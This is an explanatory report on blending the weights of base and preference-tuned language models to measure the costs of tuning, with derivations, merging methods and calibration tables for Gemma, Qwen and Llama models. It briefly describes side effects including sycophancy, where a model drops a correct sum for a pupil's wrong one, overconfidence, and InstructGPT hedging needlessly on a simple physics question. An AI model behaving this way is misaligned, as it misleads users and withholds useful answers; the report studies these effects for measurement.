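# Using Interpolation Between Base and Aligned Models to Measure the Costs of Preference Tuning

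## What preference tuning changes and why its costs are hard to measure

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements of which of several answers is better. It does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant that people want to use. It can also make the model overconfident, repetitive, deferential to its users, or narrower in the opinions it expresses. Researchers can study these side effects through interpolation, which means blending the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) from before and after tuning in varying proportions, then testing each blend. What these tests can measure depends on what a language model computes and how each stage of training changes that computation.

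### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes a sequence of tokens through several dozen layers of computation and produces, at the last position, one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities, the program exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

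p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

It then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and only three continuations matter: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Doubling all three logits raises Canberra to 87 percent and lowers Sydney to 12. This makes the model much more confident, but a test that scores only the top answer shows no difference, because the top answer is still Canberra, which is correct. If Sydney had held the highest logit, doubling would have made the model more confident in a wrong answer, and the same test would not have detected the change.

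Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues documents rather than answering requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a base model, a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories.

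Post-training is everything that developers do to a base model before release. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Ouyang's team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers. Preference tuning came next. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the resulting model was InstructGPT.

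Recent models add reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass tests. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put this stage last, after SFT and preference tuning. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, instead ran it before preference tuning, and gave the smaller of their two models further training on a published charter of principles. The Olmo 3 team also deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of the base model's training, which makes the base model a less clear starting point. Comparing a base model with its released version therefore captures a different set of changes in each family.

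### The objective

RLHF looks for a model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from π, the model in training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from a reference model, π_ref. It is the average, over the answers that π produces, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the tuned model gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely produces. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference.

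Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalizing movement away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the tuned model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is therefore partly meant to limit loss of diversity. But the reference model is normally the SFT model, so the penalty does not reverse changes that SFT has already made, and a comparison that starts from the base model includes changes that the objective never penalized.

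The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards that differ by 1. With β = 1 the tuned model gives the better-scoring answer 73 percent of the time. With β = 0.25 it does so 98 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption linking rewards to human choices, a gap of 1 means that 73 percent of judgements favour the better answer. So at β = 1 the tuned model would reproduce the judges' split, and at 0.25 it would give the majority's answer nearly always. Real training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows that a model can become far more one-sided than the people who trained it while the procedure works exactly as designed.

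Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this solution to solve for the reward. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The language model can therefore learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

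### What people have meant by "alignment tax"

People commonly call the losses from preference tuning the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The published talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), uses the term in its original, broad sense, for the cost of insisting on systems aligned with human values. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page describes two extremes, one with no tax, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and one with the maximum tax, where an aligned system is useless.

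Experimenters needed something they could measure, so they used benchmark scores. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, before they had a preference-tuned model to test. Their "alignment" was a long prompt containing fourteen example conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two sets of Python problems, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which is why their heading reads "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but the formatting of the questions affected scores much more.

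Ouyang and colleagues brought the term to RLHF. Their tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss. It raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Increasing β worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD. They cared about these losses because some people will choose an unaligned model if alignment makes models worse at tasks they value.

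Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, described the tax as forgetting. As tuning raised the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model, its translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while its common-sense scores rose and then fell. They also found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF, a form of interpolation later used to measure the tax, gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly every other remedy they tried.

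Some papers still use "alignment tax" to mean a loss on capability benchmarks. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), preference training on a full set of helpfulness data raises the alignment score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.64 to 65.40 but lowers its average on five capability benchmarks from 76.86 to 71.51. Training on a random selection of the data still raises the alignment score to 64.80, with well under half of the benchmark loss. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, extend the term to calibration and diversity, and Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, applies it to a model's repeated answers becoming alike. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) examines whether tuned models also become worse at predicting what people do. *Value Alignment Tax*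 (2026) examines how training a model for one value affects its other values, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the difficulty of implementing a safety method in that method's "safety tax".

These taxes are measured from different starting points, so a loss of five points means something different in each case. Ouyang and colleagues measured from the base model, and Lin and colleagues from the model after SFT. The Llama figures above start from a released instruct model that had already been through post-training, although the results table labels it "Base".

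### Four side effects

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model answers a series of medical questions with 95 percent confidence in each answer, but only 60 percent of the answers are correct, it is overconfident.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when a user repeats the same request. If a parent asks for a new bedtime story on ten evenings and gets ten stories about a fox who learns to share, the model's output diversity is low.

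A model is sycophantic when it defers to the user instead of telling the truth. For example, a model correctly answers a pupil's sum, the pupil doubts the answer and suggests a wrong one, and the model apologises and adopts the pupil's number.

A model's expressed opinions are the views it gives on questions that have no agreed answer. People in a town may be evenly split over closing the high street to cars, while a model asked about it a hundred times gives the same answer ninety-five times.

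### Why two finished models are not enough

The obvious experiment is to put the same questions to the base model and the aligned model (the model after preference tuning) and calculate the difference for each behaviour. Part of that difference may come from how the questions are asked. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons. Adding a few examples of instruction-following to GPT-3's prompt, without changing its weights, reduced this to 71 percent.

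Even a clean measurement of the difference between a base model and its aligned version doesn't show how the changes relate to one another. If the aligned model follows instructions much better but is also much more overconfident, each gain in instruction-following might bring a fixed loss of calibration. Or most of the gain might arrive early on the way from the base weights to the aligned weights, and most of the overconfidence late. The two finished models, the endpoints, look the same in both cases, but intermediate models can distinguish between them. If a blend with half of the weight change (λ = 0.5, where λ is the share of the change applied) keeps nine tenths of the gain and a third of the overconfidence, then most of the gain is possible without the full overconfidence.

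Training need not have passed through such a blend, so a curve over λ describes the region between two models but does not show the order in which training produced their differences. To study that order, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save during training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that this work requires open models because companies that sell access to closed models do not offer the base versions. Without those, nobody can separate the effect of post-training from the effect of being one particular model. Among open models, Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 all include a checkpoint after each stage.

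### Whether it changed, what caused it, and whether anyone wanted it

Three questions are easily confused: whether the behaviour changed, whether preference tuning caused the change, and whether the change is a cost or something the developers intended.

Comparing a base model with its released version can show that behaviour changed, but not what caused the change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. On average, post-training made the answers worse at telling the two apart. In the two models with checkpoints for every stage, this change happened during SFT rather than preference tuning. Laubrock also added 2,000 labelled authorship judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data, which improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed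 them on chat messages. Changing one part of the training while holding the rest fixed gives better evidence of cause than any comparison of finished models.

The choice of endpoints determines which training stages could have caused a change along an interpolation path. Lin and colleagues blended the models from just before and just after RLHF, so any change along their path comes from RLHF. Hu and colleagues blended base models with released instruct models, and they use "instruction tuning" for any alignment-related post-training. A change along their path could come from SFT, preference tuning or a later stage.

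Whether a change counts as a cost depends partly on what the model is meant to do. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. They argue that a model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Preference tuning is meant to produce some narrowing of this kind. Other changes are wanted but can go too far. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed factors and possible outcomes. They suspected that the cause was their own instructions, which had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

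It is also not always clear whose intention counts. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions, their customers supplied most of the prompts, and the contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed with one another in about 73 percent of comparisons. The same change can also help one user and harm another. If a model stops repeating a popular misconception, a student who asks a factual question gets a better answer, but a pollster can no longer use the model's answers to estimate how many people believe the misconception.

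## How blending the weights of two models works

Tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number or arrangement. The weights before and after tuning are therefore two lists of equal length, in which each position has the same role. Subtracting the starting weights from the tuned ones gives the change that training made, and a researcher can add any share λ of that change back to the starting model:

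θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the weights of the starting model and θ₁ is those of the tuned model. A weight that was 0.20 before tuning and 0.28 after it becomes 0.22 at λ = 0.25 and 0.24 at λ = 0.5. The same calculation applies to each of the several billion weights. The result is an ordinary model, produced without further training, that takes no more compute to run than either original.

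### From two models to a curve

The two models being blended, called the endpoints, need the same architecture and vocabulary, and one is normally trained from the other. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers usually have to start from the SFT model, which only some developers publish.

The researcher then computes the blends, often at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Hu and colleagues did this with MergeKit, an open-source merging program. Blending needs no training and can run without a graphics processor. Testing takes more computation, because the researcher has to run the same tests on every model, with the same prompts, worked examples and sampling settings. With nine blends and two endpoints, that means eleven full evaluations.

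Finally, the researcher plots the results. A graph with λ on the horizontal axis shows where along the path a behaviour changes. The researcher can also plot two behaviours against each other, with one dot for each blend, to see how much one worsens as the other improves. The blends that no other blend beats on both measures form the Pareto front, where any improvement on one measure means a loss on the other.

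Papers differ in which end of the path they label zero. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) multiply the starting model's weights by δ, so their δ = 0.3 is λ = 0.7 here.

### Spherical interpolation and DARE-TIES

The formula above follows a straight line. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which Ken Shoemake introduced in 1985 for animating rotations, follows an arc. It treats each set of weights as an arrow from the origin, with an angle Ω between the two arrows:

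θ(λ) = [ sin((1 − λ)Ω) · θ₀ + sin(λΩ) · θ₁ ] / sin Ω

The difference between the two formulas matters when the arrows point in very different directions. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular arrows of equal length, the blend is 71 percent as long as either arrow. Blending along the arc avoids this shrinkage. Tuning usually turns the weights only slightly, however, and at an angle of ten degrees the straight-line blend shrinks by just 0.4 percent, so the two formulas give almost the same weights.

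DARE-TIES combines two methods designed for merging several tuned models. DARE deletes a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, doubling them if it deletes half. When training raised a weight in one model and lowered it in another, TIES keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. A single tuned model and its base have no such conflicts, so DARE-TIES should give roughly a randomly thinned version of the linear blend.

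For Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, the choice of method made little difference at λ = 0.5. Hu and colleagues tested instruction-following with IFEval, a set of requests that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The spherical blend scored 47.5 percent, the linear blend 46.4 and the DARE-TIES blend 45.7. The methods differed more on Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. At λ = 0.4 the spherical blend scored 44.9 percent on IFEval and the linear blend 27.0, although the two were within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Weights this similar should behave similarly, so the 18-point gap on IFEval is a reason to repeat the measurement before drawing conclusions from the curve.

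### Why a blend of two working models usually works

Blending the weights of two good models does not guarantee a good model. A tiny network shows how blending can fail. It passes a number x to two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an output weight and adds the two products. With input weights of 1 and −1, and output weights of 1 and −1, the network always returns x.

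Swapping the two units makes the input weights −1 and 1 and the output weights also −1 and 1. The swapped network still returns x, just as the original does. But the average of the original and swapped weights is zero in every position, so the averaged network returns zero for every input.

The same problem arises with large models that start from different random weights, because training can assign the same function to different units in each model. A tuned model starts with the arrangement of the model it was tuned from. As long as tuning adjusts what each unit does without moving functions between units, weights in the same position still have matching roles, so averaging them makes sense.

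Researchers call two models linearly mode-connected if the loss, which measures prediction error, stays low along the straight line between their weights. A barrier is a stretch of that line where the loss rises well above its level at both ends. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied partly trained image classifiers and continued training the copies with the data in different random orders. Copies made after an early phase of training ended up linearly mode-connected. Hu and colleagues cite this work to explain why blends of a base model and its instruct version still work. This extends the original finding, which was about two copies of the same image classifier, to a language model and the base model it was trained from.

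A closer precedent is WiSE-FT, a method Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022 that blends a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from. Fine-tuning tends to improve accuracy on data like the training data but make a model less robust to other data. According to Dang and colleagues, the blend did better on other data without losing accuracy on data like the training data.

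In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the loss along straight lines between current base language models and several post-trained versions, and found no sharp barriers. The loss rose towards the post-trained end, as expected, because they measured it on the Pile, a collection of ordinary text that suits base models better. They saw similar trends in the accuracy of generated answers.

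A loss curve can stay smooth even when a model has a narrow fault, because the fault would barely change an average over billions of words of web text. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues built small models by taking a weight change from one model and adding it to another. Some of these models still answered knowledge questions well but garbled the markers that separate their reasoning from their final answer. IFEval scores only the text after the closing marker, so these models received low scores.

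Researchers keep finding linear mode connectivity, but no theorem guarantees it for a given pair of language models. Longer or more aggressive training could in principle carry a model out of the region where blending works. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes a model into a narrow, "sharp" minimum of the loss and that blending moves it back towards the base model's broader one. They present this as an interpretation and say they have no formal theory of why some blends are more accurate than both endpoints.

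### What λ would mean in the ideal case

Even when a blend works, its position on the line between the two models need not correspond to an amount of training. It does under some strong assumptions, and the argument for this has two steps.

Suppose first that the logits change in a straight line as λ goes from 0 to 1:

z(λ) = (1 − λ)z₀ + λz₁

Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, and exponentiating a weighted sum gives a product of powers. Writing π₀ and π₁ for the probabilities under the two endpoints, the blend's probabilities are

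π_λ ∝ π₀^(1−λ) · π₁^λ

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that dividing by the total makes them sum to one.

Next, suppose that π₁ is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, so that π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), with reward r and penalty strength β. Substituting this gives

π_λ ∝ π₀^(1−λ) · π₀^λ · exp(λr/β) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/λ) )

This is the RLHF solution with β/λ in place of β. The blend at λ = 0.5 is the model that training would have produced with twice the penalty, and the blend at λ = 0.25 corresponds to four times the penalty. In this ideal case, λ sets the strength of preference tuning, so a researcher can vary it to get many models from one training run.

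Suppose preference tuning raises the probability of one of two possible answers from 0.60 to 0.95. Its odds relative to the other answer then rise from 1.5 to 19. The odds at λ = 0.5 are the geometric mean of these, √(1.5 × 19) ≈ 5.3, which is a probability of about 0.84. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 0.775, which the blend already reaches at λ ≈ 0.33.

Equal steps in λ add equal amounts to the logarithm of the odds, but the probability rises quickly at first and then levels off as it nears 1. This bend in the curve therefore doesn't show that preference tuning has most of its effect early. To test whether a real path departs from the ideal, researchers need to compare it with the curve the formula predicts, not with a straight line between the two measured values.

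Tests that record only the model's top answer change abruptly on each question. If tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.95, that answer overtakes its rival at λ ≈ 0.22, so the recorded answer switches at that point and stays the same on either side of it. A benchmark score can still rise smoothly, because it averages over many questions that switch at different points.

The derivation relies on several assumptions, and real experiments strain all of them.

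The logits have to change linearly with the weights. This is plausible for a small change, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. But a language model passes its input through dozens of nonlinear layers, so whether a given change is small enough has to be measured.

The tuned model has to be the exact optimum for its reward and β. In practice, developers train for a limited time on limited data, with a network that may not be able to represent the optimum.

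π₀ has to be the reference model. If a researcher starts from the base model and the reference was the SFT model, π_SFT, the same algebra gives

π_λ ∝ π_base^(1−λ) · π_SFT^λ · exp(λr/β)

and λ now scales supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning together. Most blends of a base model with a released instruct model are of this kind. They can show how behaviour changes with the overall amount of post-training, but their λ has no translation into a penalty.

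The RLHF solution concerns the probabilities of whole answers, but a model produces one token at a time, so a mixture that is correct at every token can still give whole answers the wrong probabilities.

### Mixing logits instead of weights

The assumption about linear logits is the easiest to remove. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use logit mixing, which combines the two models' logits instead of their weights. At each token, they run both models, add the reference and aligned models' logits in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, convert the sum to probabilities and draw a token. They then give both models the extended text and repeat the process. This produces the mixture π₀^(1−λ) · π₁^λ exactly at each token.

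Logit mixing doesn't produce that mixture exactly for whole answers. Suppose both models begin an answer with "Yes" half the time and "Perhaps" half the time. After "Yes", their probabilities are identical. After "Perhaps", there are two possible continuations, and the reference model gives one a 90 percent probability while the aligned model gives the other 90 percent. An exact mixture at λ = 0.5 would begin with "Yes" in 62.5 percent of answers, because multiplying the two models' probabilities gives more weight to answers that are likely under both. Logit mixing begins with "Yes" in 50 percent, because the models' logits are identical for the first token and differ only after "Perhaps".

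Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing logit mixing with models retrained at the corresponding penalties. In a simple test, they rewarded a small model for writing summaries of a fixed length. The mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. They then trained a larger model with β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts, and used another language model, Google's PaLM 2, to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixed and retrained models were generally close. The comparison also suggested that the penalty at β = 0.1 was too strong, since models with a weaker penalty won more often.

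They also used the method to choose a setting for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model tuned with DPO at β = 0.1. In logit mixing, λ = 0.5 appeared to keep most of the chat quality, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, but it did better on school mathematics problems. This is good evidence for the dose interpretation when its conditions roughly hold, as they did here. The starting point was the SFT model, preference tuning was the only stage between it and the chat model, and the penalty was known.

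Using the same Zephyr models, Liu and colleagues found that blending the weights was feasible but gave worse results than mixing the logits. If the logits changed linearly with the weights, the two methods would have produced the same model.

Logit mixing doubles the time and memory needed for each answer because it runs two models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to reproduce the mixture's probabilities, but that requires another training run. Weight blending needs neither the extra time and memory nor the extra training, which helps explain why researchers use it despite its weaker theoretical justification.

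### Weight blending applied to RLHF

Lin and colleagues were the first to apply weight blending extensively to RLHF, aiming to reduce the alignment tax. They fine-tuned the open model OpenLLaMA-3B on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling. The model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each, and the researchers trained the model on those answers before repeating the cycle.

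To keep the old abilities, they then tried stopping the training early, penalizing changes to the weights, restricting training to a small set of added parameters (a technique known as LoRA), and penalizing changes to the model's outputs. Each method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Blending did the same, but with a better trade-off between the two than nearly all of the other methods.

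The main alternative to blending was experience replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining text into the new training. Ouyang and colleagues had used a similar method for InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay did better than blending on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that even this much text covered some abilities poorly because it was a tiny sample of the original 1.2 trillion tokens.

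For models tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Lin and colleagues also tried penalties (β) of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but blending gave a much better trade-off. In the ideal case the two methods would be equivalent, and blending a model trained with β = 0.05 at λ = 0.5 would give the same model as training with β = 0.1. The results may differ from this ideal because weight blends aren't true mixtures of the two models' probabilities, or because the PPO runs fell short of their optimum. The researchers describe the training as unstable, and with penalties below 0.05 their models collapsed before reaching the highest reward. Most of their experiments used rejection sampling, which had no β in its objective, so λ can't be converted into a penalty there.

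Their next experiment gave different layers different values of λ. They divided the model's 26 layers into input, middle and output parts, and blended one part at a time while leaving the others fully tuned. The trade-off depended strongly on which part they blended. Blending only the input layers improved both the reward and the scores on the old tasks. Lin and colleagues argue that this happens because early layers compute basic features that all tasks share, such as representations of words, and combining two somewhat different versions of those features is more reliable than using either alone. They prove a result of this kind for a much simplified classifier, and the experiment fits it, but the proof doesn't cover a real language model.

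They turned the finding into a method that searches for the best three values of λ while holding their average fixed, which gave a better trade-off than a single value for the whole model. Dividing the layers into six or nine parts gave slightly worse results than three, probably because the search began to overfit the reward. On Zephyr-7B, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of a reference system rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent, and the reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93. These gains are small, but they matter for measurement because using one λ for all layers is only one of many ways to blend two models, and the loss measured that way may be larger than the gain in alignment requires.

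Lin and colleagues recommend a blending ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, this ratio is the share of the RLHF model, so following the advice would keep only a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that alignment doesn't suffer, because their other results show reward falling as forgetting falls. The recommendation would make more sense if 0.2 were the share of the earlier model, which is λ = 0.8 in this report's notation. Anyone who reuses the number should test both readings first.

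### Beyond λ = 1

The formula also allows values of λ above 1, which continue past the tuned model in the same direction. In the ideal case, λ = 2 would correspond to preference tuning with half the penalty. Hu and colleagues tried values above 1 on the line from the base version of Gemma-3-12B through its instruct version. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| λ | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Hardest competition problems (MATH) | Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) |
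|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 19.4 | 16.3 | 42.4 |
| 1.0 (instruct model) | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 38.4 |
| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| 1.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 17.8 |
| 2.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 11.6 |

At λ = 1.1 the model has lost little of its ability. By λ = 2.0 it follows instructions less often than the base model, which had no post-training, and its score on the knowledge questions is close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten options. At that point the blend no longer behaves like a more heavily tuned model, because stronger preference tuning might make a model repetitive or overconfident but wouldn't normally erase its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

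Algebra suggests why blending fails sooner outside the endpoints than between them. Suppose a logit follows a slight curve, z₀ + aλ + bλ², instead of a straight line. Its distance from the straight line through the two endpoints is bλ(λ − 1). This error is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the blend is one of the original models. Between them it is largest halfway, where its size is b/4. Past the second model it keeps growing, and at λ = 2 it is 2b, eight times as large as at the halfway point.

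Mixing logits removes this source of error, and the results above λ = 1 are milder. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) added one extra layer to each of several SFT models and trained only that layer with DPO. They mixed the logits that each model produced with and without the trained layer. One of their tests was Arena-Hard, in which another model judges responses to demanding user requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the Arena-Hard win rate from 24.4 to 34.3 percent but lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.7 to 54.7 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate rose from 45.1 to 50.3 percent, but the score for second replies in a conversation dropped from 6.70 to 5.58 out of 10.

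Logit mixing also has limits. On the Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues found that the judge rated mixed and retrained models similarly even above λ = 1. But as λ grew, the two kinds of model differed more in how often they gave the better of two summaries a higher probability. In another task, they asked a model to turn lists of arguments into flowing prose without adding anything. Raising λ to 2 reduced the invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted meaningless fragments.

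Gemma's collapse can't be attributed to weight blending alone, because Hu and colleagues extrapolated a company's entire post-training, while Zhu and colleagues extrapolated a single stage of DPO in a single layer. A fair test would extend one pair of models past λ = 1 by both methods and compare each result with a model retrained at the lower penalty.

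## What interpolation shows about calibration

Researchers have used interpolation to measure calibration more fully than the other three side effects. The results come mainly from one study, in which Hu and colleagues blended base models with released instruct models. Their curves show the effect of post-training as a whole, so we need other evidence to determine how much of the damage comes from preference tuning.

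### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers record a model's confidence in each answer and sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are correct. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · | accₘ − confₘ |

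Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of correct answers in the bin and confₘ is the average confidence there. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into three bins:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

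The ECE is 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.155. Most of it comes from the last bin, where the model is nearly certain but wrong 30 percent of the time.

A model can have a low ECE and still know little. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model that always gives each of four options a 25 percent probability has an ECE of zero, although it is only guessing.

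ECE is never smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy, so average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE. In the example, that maximum is 63 percent plus 15.5 percentage points, or 78.5 percent. The model's average confidence equals this maximum because no bin is underconfident.

Confidence can mean either the probability a model assigns to its answer or the confidence it states. For multiple-choice questions, Xiao's team calculate the first from token probabilities, dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of A, B, C and D. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second, with models asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. A stated confidence is generated text, so tuning can change it without changing the probability of the answer. The interpolation results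 below use token probabilities.

### Eight base models and their instruct versions

Hu and colleagues posted their study in October 2025 and published it in July 2026. They blended the base and aligned versions of four sizes of Gemma-3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. For seven of the eight pairs, they reported results in steps of 0.1 in λ. Their main method was spherical interpolation. They repeated the Gemma and Qwen blends with linear interpolation and DARE-TIES, and the Llama blends with DARE-TIES only.

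Besides MMLU-Pro, IFEval and the hardest MATH problems, they used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that non-experts struggle with even with web access, and BBH, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. They calculated ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH. The table gives the MMLU-Pro results for the spherical blends. The "straight line" column is the average of the base and instruct ECE.

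| Model | Accuracy (%): base / λ = 0.5 / instruct | Base ECE | Instruct ECE | ECE at λ = 0.5 | Straight line at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 / 30.6 / 29.8 | 0.024 | 0.642 | 0.272 | 0.333 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 / 44.1 / 39.8 | 0.024 | 0.533 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 / 51.9 / 47.8 | 0.037 | 0.478 | 0.219 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 / 29.0 / 28.1 | 0.055 | 0.33 | 0.113 | 0.19 |
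| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 / 36.4 / 32.8 | 0.044 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 / 45.5 / 43.1 | 0.063 | 0.451 | 0.148 | 0.257 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 / 36.5 / 37.7 | 0.059 | 0.191 | 0.049 | 0.125 |

Every instruct model is worse calibrated than its base model, but the gap varies widely. The ECE of Gemma-3-12B rises about twentyfold and that of Llama-3.1-8B about threefold. Llama's smaller increase fits a remark by Xiao and colleagues, who left Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B out of their experiments because its calibration was already decent.

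Calibration worsens because confidence rises, not because accuracy falls. On GPQA, Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy barely changed, from 34.7 to 33.6 percent, but its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.597.

Six of the seven halfway blends in the table are more accurate than both parents. The largest gain is at λ = 0.9, where Qwen2.5-3B reaches 37.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, five points above its better parent, with an ECE of 0.267 compared with the instruct model's 0.469. These gains are unlikely to be noise, because accuracy rises and falls smoothly along most of the paths and the blending methods give nearly the same results. The GPQA gains are less certain, because Gemma-3-12B's scores fluctuate by up to about a point between neighbouring values of λ and its best spherical blend beats the base model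 by only 1.1 points.

The accuracy gains of more than four points in the paper's conclusion are measured against the instruct model. For Gemma-3-12B, the best blend is 4.4 points above the instruct model but only 1.9 above the base model, so more than half of that gain recovers accuracy lost in post-training.

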